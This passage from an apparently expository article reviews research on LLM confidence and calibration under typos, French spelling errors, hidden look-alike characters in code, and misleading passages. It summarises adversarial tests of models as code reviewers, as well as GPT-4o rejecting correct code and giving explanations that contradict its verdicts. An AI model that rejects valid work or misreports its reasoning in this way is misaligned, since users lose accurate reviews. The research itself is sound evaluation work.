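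A simpler possibility, which requires no separate guardrail, is that GPT-4o read the odd characters as part of the code and judged the code faulty. That judgment could be correct, because a look-alike letter in the wrong place can stop a program from running, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their changes may prevent code from compiling. The changes are supposed to leave the right answer the same. But if one breaks the code, "Yes, it matches the description" is no longer the right answer, even though the code looks the same on the screen.

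In one of the study's security scenarios, a model approves code with hidden characters. Copying the code into another program then strips them out, so the text that runs is not the text that the model reviewed. The researchers call this a false approval, but their scoring counts "Yes" on altered code as right. By the standard of that scenario, GPT-4o was the safest of the three models, even though it got the worst score.

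Detection by the model or by a filter around it fits the flat results better than a failure to read does. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the model or a filter would be doing the detecting.

### The missing control items

The study had no items for which "No" was the right answer. This limits what even the perfect scores on clean code can show, because a program that always printed "Yes" would also get 100%.

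Two studies by Jin and Chen show how much this matters (Chen also worked on the hidden-character study). In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave models correct code and asked whether it met the stated requirement. With a plain yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o accepted only 52% to 64% of it, depending on the problem set. In the hidden-character study, the same model family accepted all the clean code. That study's LeetCode problems may have been much easier, or the wording of its question may have favoured "Yes".

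The follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), added controls by pairing each correct program with a buggy version, so it could measure how often a model rejects correct code and how often it accepts buggy code. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26% to 36% of the correct programs and accepted 2% to 11% of the buggy ones. When also asked for an explanation, it rejected 59% and 74% of the correct programs in the two larger sets and accepted none of the buggy ones.

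GPT-4o thus tended to find fault with ordinary, unaltered code, and a small change to the prompt made this tendency much stronger. A general bias towards "No" can't by itself explain a fall from 100% to 1%, but it makes it more plausible that a few odd characters could lead the model to reject code it could read.

Controls would also have changed the headline score of −19%, even if the model had behaved the same way. If half of the altered items had "No" as the right answer and GPT-4o had said "No" to everything, as it nearly did, its accuracy would have been 50%. With a clean average of 81%, the formula would have given a score between +16%, if the mean confidence of its correct "No" answers was 51%, and +40%, if it was 99%.

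Controls would have shown whether GPT-4o could still read the altered code. If the probability of "Yes" was higher for matching descriptions than for mismatched ones, the model must still have understood some of the code, even if it replied "No" both times. A discrimination measure such as AUROC could detect this difference. If the probabilities were the same, the model either couldn't read the code or wasn't using what it read.

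Two further tests could help separate the explanations. One reverses the question, so that the model must answer "Yes" to reject the code. The other puts the odd characters only in a comment, a note to human readers that has no effect when the program runs. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | "Does the code fail to match the description?" | Odd characters only in a comment |
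|---|---|---|
| The model can't read the altered code | Little better than guessing | Accepts the code |
| The model judges the altered code to be broken | "Yes" | Accepts the code |
| A filter returns "No" whenever it detects odd characters | "No" | "No" |

Jin and Chen's results suggest some caution about asking a model for its reasons, which Wen, Zhu and Chen had earlier recommended as a safeguard. Jin and Chen had a second copy of GPT-4o check whether GPT-4o's explanations supported its verdicts, and it flagged 61 contradictions. In 93% of them, the verdict was "No" but the explanation described the code as fine.

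### Tests of newer models

OpenAI limits access to log probabilities, so researchers can't simply rerun the study on most of the company's later models. They can still test whether newer models answer correctly, and the results vary widely between models.

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested models on school mathematics problems filled with invisible characters. The answers were numbers, so a model couldn't fail just by defaulting to "No". The table shows accuracy with one or three invisible characters after every visible one.

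| Model | Clean | One per character | Three per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |

Larger models in the same family did better, while Meta's Llama models could hardly handle the altered text at all. DeepSeek-Reasoner's results show that a model can read text in which three-quarters of the characters are noise. This weakens the idea that hidden characters make text unreadable to language models in general, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o could read such text.

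Zhuo and colleagues also tested how much of the harm came from splitting words rather than from the added characters. When they split clean problems into single-character tokens, most of the larger models lost less than 10 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.6% to 93.0%. The added characters themselves therefore did most of the harm to these models.

Having room to write helped Qwen3-30B handle invisible characters. With its reasoning mode off, it solved 43% of the problems that had one invisible character after each visible one. An instruction to remove the noise first raised this to 66%, and a worked example raised it to 79%. Even without the instruction, the model was right in about 50% of the replies where it tried to write out a clean version of the problem, compared with 33% of the rest. Wen, Zhu and Chen limited their models to one word, which left no room to do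 this.

Commercial chatbots can often reconstruct damaged text, but they do so partly from memory. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to make it harder to cheat on homework. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, they found that ChatGPT and Gemini could answer well-known textbook questions even when look-alikes had replaced nearly all the characters, or when an important word was missing, probably because the models had seen the originals in training. LeetCode problems are also widely available online, so GPT-3.5 may have given some of its "Yes" answers because it recognised a familiar exercise, instead of reading the altered code.

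A model can also get an answer wrong by relying on memory. Alexander and colleagues took a textbook exercise about the product of two numbers x and y and changed it to ask about 7x and y. When they replaced the 7 with a look-alike character, ChatGPT dropped it without comment and gave a fluent proof of the original exercise.

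## What do typos and rewordings do to confidence?

Typos, missing accents and reworded instructions are far more common than hidden characters. In a controlled test of small spelling mistakes, average confidence and accuracy both fell by less than two points, and the number of confident errors barely changed. Tests of stated confidence are less reassuring, because a model can change its answer and still report almost the same confidence.

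### Small mistakes in French

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) put together 4,200 French questions in three versions each: the original, one with a few mistakes, and one with those mistakes plus more. The questions cover seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and guessing the rating of a product review, and each has two to five answer options.

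Each question got only one kind of mistake. Some lost apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), some lost accents ("ecole" for "école"), and some got typos that replaced a letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard. The lighter versions changed about 5% of the words and the heavier ones about 10%, or half that for apostrophes, because fewer French words contain one.

A test like this works only if the edits don't change the correct answer. The researchers therefore left alone numbers and any words whose meaning a question asked about, and they excluded typos that spell another common word. Two language models screened every item, and three people with good French checked a random sample of 210. After these checks, the researchers replaced four items. The answers are therefore more likely to have stayed correct than those in the study of invisible characters, where some changes may have broken the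 code.

The tests used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model had to choose an option without reasoning first, and its confidence score was the probability it assigned to that option.

These scores are unusual because the researchers averaged the log probabilities of all the tokens in a reply such as "A)" before applying softmax. If the tokenizer splits "A)" into two tokens and the bracket's probability is close to 1, averaging halves the differences between the options' log probabilities, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2.

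The table compares the original questions with the heavier versions, using the 3,360 questions set aside for testing. A confident error is a wrong answer with a score of at least 0.8, and the rates are shares of all questions.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in mean confidence (points) | Confident errors, clean | Confident errors, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
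| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | −1.8 | −1.0 | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | −1.3 | −1.5 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | −0.7 | −1.4 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | −1.3 | −1.1 | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | −1.2 | −0.8 | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | −0.6 | −0.5 | 16.6% | 16.9% |

Accuracy fell in every model, but only the drops in the two smaller Qwen3 models were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Confidence fell by a similar amount, so the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than a point in every model.

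The choice of model affects the rate of confident errors far more than spelling mistakes do. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B are about equally accurate, but Gemma made six times as many confident errors on clean questions. About 78% of Gemma's wrong answers had a confidence score of 0.8 or more, compared with 14% for Qwen3-32B. Spelling mistakes changed each model's rate of confident errors by at most about 1.2 percentage points.

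Two other measures, the Brier score and log loss, got worse in all six models. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is not comparable with the Brier scores in earlier sections. Log loss is the average of −log p(correct answer), which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

Log loss can rise even when accuracy doesn't fall. If the probability of a right answer drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the model still gets the question right, but its log loss on that question rises from 0.22 to 0.36. This is why Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy than Qwen3-14B but its log loss rose more (0.024 against 0.018). Larger models in both families kept more of their accuracy, but their probabilities were not consistently steadier.

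Keyboard typos lowered accuracy the most, by 0.9 to 4.0 points in the heavier versions. Missing accents lowered it less, even though they affected the same share of words. Missing apostrophes also lowered it less, but they affected only half as many words, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### Which answers change

Answers changed more often than the small drops in accuracy suggest. When the mistakes in the questions were heavier, Gemma-3-4B changed its answer on 11.5% of them: 5.3% went from right to wrong, 4.0% from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Because the first two kinds of change partly cancel out, accuracy fell by only about 1.3 percentage points.

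Yu and colleagues tested which right answers were most likely to turn wrong. They sorted each model's right answers on clean questions by the top-two margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two leading options, and split them into four equal groups. If margins made no difference, each group would contain about 25% of the answers that turned wrong. The group with the smallest margins contained between 83% and 94% of them in five of the six models, and 63% in Gemma-3-4B.

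The heavier mistakes turned 79 of Qwen3-32B's roughly 2,710 right answers wrong, and 74 of these came from the quarter with the smallest margins. A right answer in that quarter had about an 11% chance of turning wrong, compared with about 0.25% in the other three quarters combined.

Typos mostly overturned answers that were nearly tied, which also helps explain why confident errors didn't become more common. A small change in the scores can put the wrong option ahead in a near tie without giving it a large lead. In Qwen3-32B, 2.3% of all answers went from right to wrong, but the rate of confident errors fell slightly. Most of the new errors must have had scores below 0.8, unless a similar number of old confident errors disappeared.

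Some changes involved much bigger shifts, though. Across all questions, the heavier mistakes lowered the gap between the correct option's log score and its strongest rival's by an average of only 0.10 to 0.22. Among answers that turned wrong, the gap fell by 0.9 to 1.5 in the Qwen3 models and by 3.4 to 3.8 in the Gemma models. A fall of 3.8 divides the ratio of the correct option's probability to its rival's by about 45.

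Typos changed wrong answers more often than right ones. By the published rates, the heavier typos changed about 3% to 9% of right answers, depending on the model, and about 9% to 17% of wrong ones. A user who got a wrong answer and retyped the question with a few typos would therefore usually get the same answer again.

The models could still use most of the misspelled words. Deleting these words shrank the gap in favour of the correct option four to five times as much as misspelling them did. The exceptions were questions where Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B had switched from right to wrong. On those questions, misspelling the words did more harm on average than deleting them, so the misspelled words must have pushed the models towards the wrong answer.

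### When 46% stops meaning 46%

A model's confidence can stay the same when questions contain mistakes, even though fewer of its answers are right. Among answers to which Qwen3-14B gave a confidence between 40% and 50%, the average confidence was about 46% on both clean and altered questions. On clean questions, 50.9% of these answers were right, so the confidence was slightly too low. On questions with heavier mistakes, only 33.6% were right, so it was much too high.

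The overall ECE does not reflect this. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 6.5 to 6.0 points, because most answers have higher confidence and the relation between confidence and accuracy barely changed above 80%. Yu and colleagues chose this group as an illustration from ten confidence bins for each of six models, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The group may also contain different answers in the two conditions. A typo can raise or lower an answer's score enough to move it into the group, and the answers that move in may be right less often than the ones they replace. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a typo moved the answer into the group.

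### Why a temperature from clean questions still worked

Yu and colleagues also corrected the scores with temperature scaling, described earlier. They chose the temperature T that gave the lowest log loss on 840 clean questions, separate from the 3,360 test questions, and applied the same T to the versions with mistakes.

The best temperatures were 1.15, 1.22 and 0.82 for the three Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, and 2.03, 1.89 and 2.38 for the Gemma models. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. New temperatures fitted on questions with heavier mistakes differed from these by at most about 4%.

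The reason lies in what determines the best T. Setting the derivative of the log loss to zero gives the condition

average of s_correct = average of Σₖ p_T(k) × sₖ

Here sₖ is the model's log score for option k, and p_T(k) is the probability that softmax gives that option at temperature T. The left side is the score the correct options actually get, and the right side is the score they would get on average if the corrected probabilities were true. Overconfidence means the right side is larger, and raising T lowers it until the two sides match.

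Mistakes in the input can lower both the scores of the correct options and the model's confidence. If the two fall together, the old temperature can still balance them. The table fits this explanation, since accuracy and mean confidence drop by similar amounts. The old temperature would fail if accuracy collapsed while confidence stayed high.

The improvements were large for the Gemma models. On questions with heavier mistakes, the correction lowered ECE from 16.6 to 3.1 points for Gemma-3-27B and from 4.6 to 1.5 points for Qwen3-32B.

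An extremely confident error can remain confident after the correction, as in the earlier image recognition example. Gemma-3-27B's temperature lowers a score of 99.9% on a two-option question only to 95%. Qwen3-32B had been slightly underconfident, so its temperature raises a score of 90% to 94%, even when the answer is wrong.

A single temperature also can't correct the group of answers at 46%, because it would give a clean question and an altered one the same corrected score whenever the model gave their options the same scores, even though accuracy at those scores had changed. A temperature that lowered log loss across all the questions combined raised it on some of the seven tasks. Using a separate temperature for each task removed most of these increases.

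Correcting the input with an automatic spelling checker raised accuracy on the versions with more mistakes by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Using both the checker and the temperature gave a lower Brier score and log loss than either alone, in every model and at both levels of mistakes. For Qwen3-8B, the checker turned 83 wrong answers right but also turned 52 right answers wrong.

### When stated confidence barely moves

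The French scores came from token probabilities, which can fall slightly whenever an input gets harder to read. A stated percentage is less able to change by small amounts if a model nearly always chooses 90 or 95.

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) edited questions and asked models to answer them and state their confidence. The edits included common typos and changes to whole words, such as swapping in a synonym. Their main tests used two older models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 200 questions from each of three datasets.

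Typos and word changes hardly affected GPT-3.5's average confidence on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but they changed many of its answers. Average confidence fell from 94.1% to 93.4% after word changes and from 94.4% to 93.4% after typos. Word changes altered 21.6% of the answers that had been right and 50.7% of those that had been wrong. Typos altered 33.3% and 59.5%, respectively.

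These figures are enough to estimate how confident the wrong answers were. With 200 questions, the shares for word changes fit 125 right answers and 75 wrong ones before editing. Editing changed 27 of the right answers and 38 of the wrong ones, so between 64 answers (if all 38 became right) and 102 (if none did) were wrong afterward. Even if GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence on every right answer, its wrong answers must have averaged at least 79% for the overall mean to be 93.4%.

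Obadinma and Zhu chose their edits to lower the model's stated confidence, rather than sampling at random from what people type. An ordinary typo is therefore probably much less likely to change the answer than these figures suggest. But the small drop in confidence is more striking, because the edits were chosen to cause one.

A less selective test supports the same conclusion. Obadinma and Zhu also used an existing collection of film-review sentences that had been altered to cause wrong answers rather than to reduce confidence. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence dropped by 5% at most.

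Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable, because the word changes included removing words and swapping neighbouring ones, which can change a question's meaning. For example, removing "not" from a question changes the right answer. Typos are less likely to change the meaning, so the typo results are better evidence that a model can give a new answer to the same question with nearly the same confidence.

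The method of asking for confidence made a big difference. When GPT-3.5 had to break its answer into steps and rate each one, typos lowered its average confidence on TruthfulQA from 69.1% to 55.9%. When asked directly, it had given scores near the top of the scale, and typos hardly changed them. That steadiness does not make the direct method more reliable.

Obadinma and Zhu ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Averaged over the datasets and ways of asking, word changes lowered confidence by just under 5 points for both models. As in the French test, wrong answers changed more often than right ones. The word changes altered 33% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 13% of its right ones. For Llama, the figures were 62% and 27%.

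### A good score from an estimator that ignores the answer

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question and "Sydney" to another, and states 95% confidence both times. At least one answer is a confident error. A steady score is desirable when the answer stays the same, but when the answer changes, an unchanged score can mean that the model's confidence has little to do with its answer.

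The usual measures can miss this problem. In the simulation described earlier, where a score of 0.5 for every answer produced a perfect ECE, Xia and colleagues also included an estimator that uses only the question. Each of the 100,000 simulated questions has a probability q of being answered correctly, with q spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simulation generates ten answers to each question, and the estimator gives all ten a confidence of q, whether or not they are right.

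This estimator has an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. The low ECE is expected, because answers with a score of 80% come from questions where 80% of answers are right. The Brier score is the average of q(1 − q), which is 1/6.

The AUROC is harder to see, but it follows from where right and wrong answers come from. Easy questions produce most of the right answers, so the density of q among right answers is 2q. Among wrong answers it is 2(1 − q), and the share of wrong answers with a value below q is 2q − q². The chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one is therefore

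AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2q × (2q − q²) dq = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

All of this ability comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. Among answers to the same question, every right answer ties with every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5. The estimator would help in deciding which questions to send to a human expert, but not in deciding whether to believe "Canberra" or "Sydney".

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

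Xia and colleagues propose three measures that need no answer key and can detect such an estimator or check whether its scores are steady.

- **Robustness** concerns the wording of the instruction. The researchers give a model ten versions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and keep those that lead to an answer with the same meaning as the first. Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence scores, averaged over questions.
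- **Stability** concerns the wording of the answer. The model answers the same prompt ten times with random sampling, and the researchers group answers that mean the same thing. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation within the largest group, again averaged over questions.
- **Sensitivity** concerns the meaning of the answer. It compares scores in the largest group, A, with scores in the smallest, B:

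sensitivity = average of |D(A, B) − D(A, A)|

D is the average distance between the score of an answer from one group and the score of an answer from the other. Subtracting D(A, A) removes the variation that comes from wording alone.

The question-only estimator has a perfect stability of 1 but a sensitivity of 0, as does an estimator that gives every answer 90% confidence. High stability is therefore useful only if sensitivity is also high.

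The researchers then tested ten real estimators on eleven models, mostly open-weight models with 7 billion to 123 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. The models answered short factual questions from four datasets. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers meant the same thing. The table shows results for five of the estimators on PopQA, the hardest dataset, averaged over the models.

| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
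|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

SAPLMA and P(IK) are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. SAPLMA uses the activity at the end of the answer. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", uses the activity at the end of the question, before there is an answer, so it is a real version of the estimator in the simulation. It is well calibrated, has an AUROC of 0.82, and came out best overall when Xia and colleagues combined the rankings on all their measures. But because its score doesn't depend on the answer, it gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score.

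Stated confidence is nearly as insensitive in this table, and its robustness and stability are also very high. Those two scores are misleading on their own, because the models were consistently and badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.61.

Robustness is also limited because it counts only the instructions that led to the same answer. This leaves out the cases where the answer changed, in which a steady score would be most misleading. On average, 64% of the ten wordings led to the same answer on PopQA, and 88% did on TriviaQA. The other 36% on PopQA produced a different answer, even though only the instruction had changed and the model chose the most probable token each time.

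A high average can also hide large swings in confidence. Xia and colleagues describe a question about the element with the symbol Ti, worded ten ways. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers to all ten wordings, but stated 100% confidence for five and 0% for the other five.

Stated confidence depends more on how one asks for it than on how one asks the question. Its average standard deviation was about 1.4 points when the researchers reworded the instruction for answering, and about 8.7 points when they reworded the request for confidence, for example by asking for "certainty" or using a different scale.

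### A sensitive score can point the wrong way

Sensitivity measures how far confidence moves, not whether it moves in the right direction. Xia and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The model stated 0% confidence when it gave the correct answer, "Concave", and 100% when it answered "Convex". This example gets the maximum sensitivity of 1, even though the model was confident only in the wrong answer.

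Low sensitivity isn't always a fault. If a model gives two different wrong answers, an ideal confidence estimator might score both at 5%. The measure doesn't account for whether answers are correct, so it can't distinguish this case from one in which a right and a wrong answer get the same score.

To investigate this, the researchers separated the questions by whether the two groups of answers differed in correctness. P(True) had a sensitivity of 0.35 when one answer was right and the other wrong, and 0.23 when both were right or both wrong. A useful score should change more when correctness differs, as P(True) did. For stated confidence, the figures were 0.089 and 0.084, so its scores differed slightly between answers, but hardly more when only one was right.

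### Misleading and irrelevant passages

Typos make a question harder to read, but a false passage can give the model a reason to be confident in a wrong answer. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o by adding passages to science questions from SciQ, trivia questions, and mathematics problems from GSM8K.

Some passages supported the right answer. The misleading ones had every sentence replaced with a conflicting one, and the irrelevant ones came from other questions in the same dataset. The table shows mean stated confidence followed by accuracy, both in per cent.

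| Model and dataset | No passage | Supporting | Misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 85.1 / 67.0 | 94.3 / 84.1 | 82.7 / 57.2 | 71.4 / 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 74.0 / 7.8 | 99.8 / 95.1 | 93.1 / 2.3 | 76.5 / 6.6 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 92.5 / 73.0 | 98.6 / 91.5 | 87.5 / 67.5 | 86.1 / 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 92.4 / 24.0 | 99.1 / 97.0 | 88.3 / 16.5 | 89.0 / 19.5 |

The most extreme result came from GPT-3.5 on mathematics with misleading passages, where its average confidence rose by 19 points while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Even if the few right answers all got 100% confidence, the wrong ones must have averaged at least 92.9%. None of the results for typos shows a similar rise in average confidence.

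The other rows show that misleading passages don't always have this effect. On the science questions, both models became less confident as well as less accurate. GPT-4o also became slightly less confident on mathematics, though its confidence still averaged 88% when only one answer in six was right. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o on just 200 questions per dataset because of the cost.

False sentences did little harm if the true ones were still there. When the researchers kept the supporting passage and added conflicting versions of half its sentences, GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy on science questions were almost the same as with the supporting passage alone. But when the passage had no true sentences left, both were lower than with no passage at all.

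A wrong answer in this test may not be the model's own mistake, since people often supply a document because they want the model to rely on it. A high score might then mean that the passage supports the answer, rather than that the answer is true, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which.

Kim and colleagues treat any change in confidence after an irrelevant passage as a failure, because such a passage gives no reason to revise a belief. By that standard, GPT-3.5 did badly on the science questions, where its confidence fell by 13.7 points. But its accuracy fell by 14.0 points, so someone relying on the answers would want confidence to fall too, because a fixed score wouldn't reflect the drop in accuracy.

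In a separate test on science questions, every passage contained the right answer and nothing in it was meant to mislead. Some passages were attributed to a reputable authority and others to an anonymous post. Both models stated higher confidence but were less accurate when the source seemed reputable. More detailed passages had the same effect.

### How well each test can find confident errors

The four studies alter different things, and only one of them counts confident errors directly.

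| Study | What changed | What it can show about confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Letters and marks in the question | How often they occur before and after the change |
| Obadinma and Zhu | Letters and words, selected to lower confidence | A minimum for the average confidence of wrong answers |
| Xia and colleagues | The instruction, or the answer itself | Whether different answers get similar scores, but not which answer is wrong |
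| Kim and colleagues | The passage that comes with the question | Average confidence on wrong answers, if accuracy is very low |

The French design is the strongest of these because it keeps the right answer fixed and reports probabilities alongside accuracy. But its totals can still hide changes in which answers are wrong. If the rate of confident errors stays at 8%, for example, the model could be making the same mistakes each time or new ones in place of the old.

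To separate the two, researchers would need to record whether each question was answered correctly, and with what confidence, both before and after the change. A right answer at 60% confidence that becomes a wrong one at 55% is an ordinary error, and a system that sends answers below 80% to a reviewer would have sent both. But that system would accept the wrong answer without review if confidence were 95% before and after the change.

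## What is a model's confidence measuring when it is wrong?

If a typo turns a right answer into a wrong one and the confidence stays at 95%, the score isn't tracking correctness closely. Researchers have proposed several explanations of what it tracks instead, and a high score on a wrong answer means something different under each.

| Account of confidence | What a high score on a wrong answer would mean |
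|---|---|
| An estimate of correctness | The model evaluated the answer and got the evaluation wrong |
| A strength of preference | The wrong answer was far ahead of its rivals |
| The consistency of the model's outputs | The model would give the same wrong answer again |
| A learned habit of sounding sure | Very little, since most answers get a high score |

More than one explanation can be true, and token probabilities and stated percentages may have different ones. Experiments from 2026 suggest that token probabilities mostly show how strongly a model prefers an answer. A stated percentage seems to come from a separate evaluation just after the answer, and it is a better predictor of whether the model will keep that answer than of whether the answer is right.

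### An ideal observer and its mistakes

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, borrowed a test from neuroscience. It starts with an ideal observer, a mathematical model of how to choose between two options, such as which of two circles is larger. The true evidence is Δ, which is positive if the first option is correct and further from zero when the difference is plainer. The observer has only a noisy version of it:

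d = Δ + ε

Here ε is random noise. The observer picks the first option if d is positive and the second if it is negative. The further d is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be right, so the observer can work out its confidence from the size of d alone.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the first option is correct. The averages follow from the formula:

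| Evidence Δ | Share of choices that are wrong | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As the question gets easier, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones, a pattern neuroscientists call a folded X. Strong evidence normally puts d far on the correct side, so when noise pushes d across zero, it usually lands just past it. Confident errors on easy questions are very rare for an ideal observer. When Δ is 2, d falls below −1 about once in 740 trials, compared with once in 15 when Δ is 0.5.

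The researchers used the gap between the two answers' logits as a stand-in for d. A model computes the same logits every time it gets the same image, so they supplied the noise by varying irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a circle. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images, compared the contrast of two patches, compared the sizes of two circles, and judged whether a shape was angular or round. In the contrast task, as the evidence got stronger, the gap grew when the answer was right (a slope of 8.08) and shrank when it was wrong (−1.11). Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger gap were also more likely to be right.

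Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3 showed the same pattern, except that the line for Gemma 3's wrong answers was flat in the contrast task. The researchers left out one task for Gemma 4 because its accuracy was close to chance.

The pattern also appeared in a memory task, in which Qwen had to say which of two cities had more people. It was right on 61.8% of 50,000 pairs. When Qwen wrongly chose a city that was much smaller than the other, the gap between the logits tended to be small.

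In a more complex task, the models answered questions about blurred pictures of several objects. The gap still helped to predict which answers were right, but it no longer shrank on wrong answers as the picture got clearer. It stayed about the same in three of the four comparisons and grew in the other. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this doesn't count against their account, because nobody knows how blur changes the evidence inside the model. That is reasonable, but it limits the strictest test to simple tasks, and most of the worrying confident errors occur in complex tasks.

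Even the simple tasks can't show whether confidence is an estimate of correctness or a measure of how strongly the model prefers its answer, since any quantity that grows with the size of d would produce the same pattern. To tell them apart, researchers would have to make the evidence less reliable without changing its strength. An estimate of correctness would adjust for the lower reliability, so answers given at 80% confidence would still be right 80% of the time, but they would be right less often if confidence measured only strength of preference.

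In the French spelling test, fewer of Qwen3-14B's answers at about 46% confidence were right when the questions contained mistakes. This one hand-picked result hints that confidence may reflect a raw preference, which would produce the same pattern.

### Consistency instead of correctness

A model might do better if it learned to predict its own mistakes. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to do this with multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict its accuracy, defined as the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

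The researchers compared these predictions with the model's output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 if all the options have equal probability and 1 if a single option has all of it.

The two quantities can differ widely when a model is confidently wrong. In the earlier example with logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0, the model chose A when the answer was B. Its consistency is 0.89, but it gave the correct option a probability of only 0.018. The model would report 2% confidence if it could predict its own accuracy, but 89% if it relied on its consistency.

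Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers were now reading the prediction from the network's internal activity instead of asking the model for a number.

Whether the models' learned predictions matched accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. In arithmetic, where the test topics were very similar to the training topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Qwen never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, on the medical questions, even though it chose the correct option far less often than that on many of them. Its confidence was often high when it reliably chose the same wrong option.

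Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency on questions about science or medicine. More generally, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the predictions were to consistency. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned how well they do on particular topics, much as an outside observer could, and that this knowledge doesn't transfer to new topics.

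This kind of consistency comes from the probabilities in a single run. For a one-letter answer at a temperature of 1, repeated runs would measure nearly the same thing, since an option with a probability of 0.97 would come up in about 97% of them, so the preference and consistency accounts are hard to tell apart. They are easier to distinguish when a model reasons first, because different runs can then reach different answers, each with a final-token probability close to 1.

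### Why a false belief looks like knowledge

Training text contains mistakes, and a model can learn a false statement as firmly as a true one. A further term in the ideal-observer formula shows what happens then:

d = Δ + b + ε

The term b is a fixed error in what the model has learned about this question. Suppose the true evidence is 1 and b is −3. The values of d centre on −2, so about 98% of the answers are wrong, and the average size of d on those wrong answers is 2.06. The model is just as confident as it would be on an easy question that it gets right.

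The model is also just as consistent. Noise rarely moves d from −2 to above zero, so the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time. High confidence and high consistency have the same cause here, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the answer is right. This fits the Japanese presupposition questions, on which LLM-jp's replies were very stable but mostly wrong.

A well-calibrated model can still be confidently wrong, because one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is wrong. If nothing in the model distinguishes the wrong answers from the right ones, 90% is the best probability it can assign to each answer in that group.

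Base models, which have learned only to predict text, are often calibrated in this way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would probably make such an easy improvement. The correction requires the model to estimate how likely it is to give each answer, but not to identify the correct one.

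Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but instruction-trained models and base models that reasoned before answering were not. The researchers prove the link between calibration and prediction loss, but other steps in their explanation remain conjectures with partial support.

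### When the stated number takes shape

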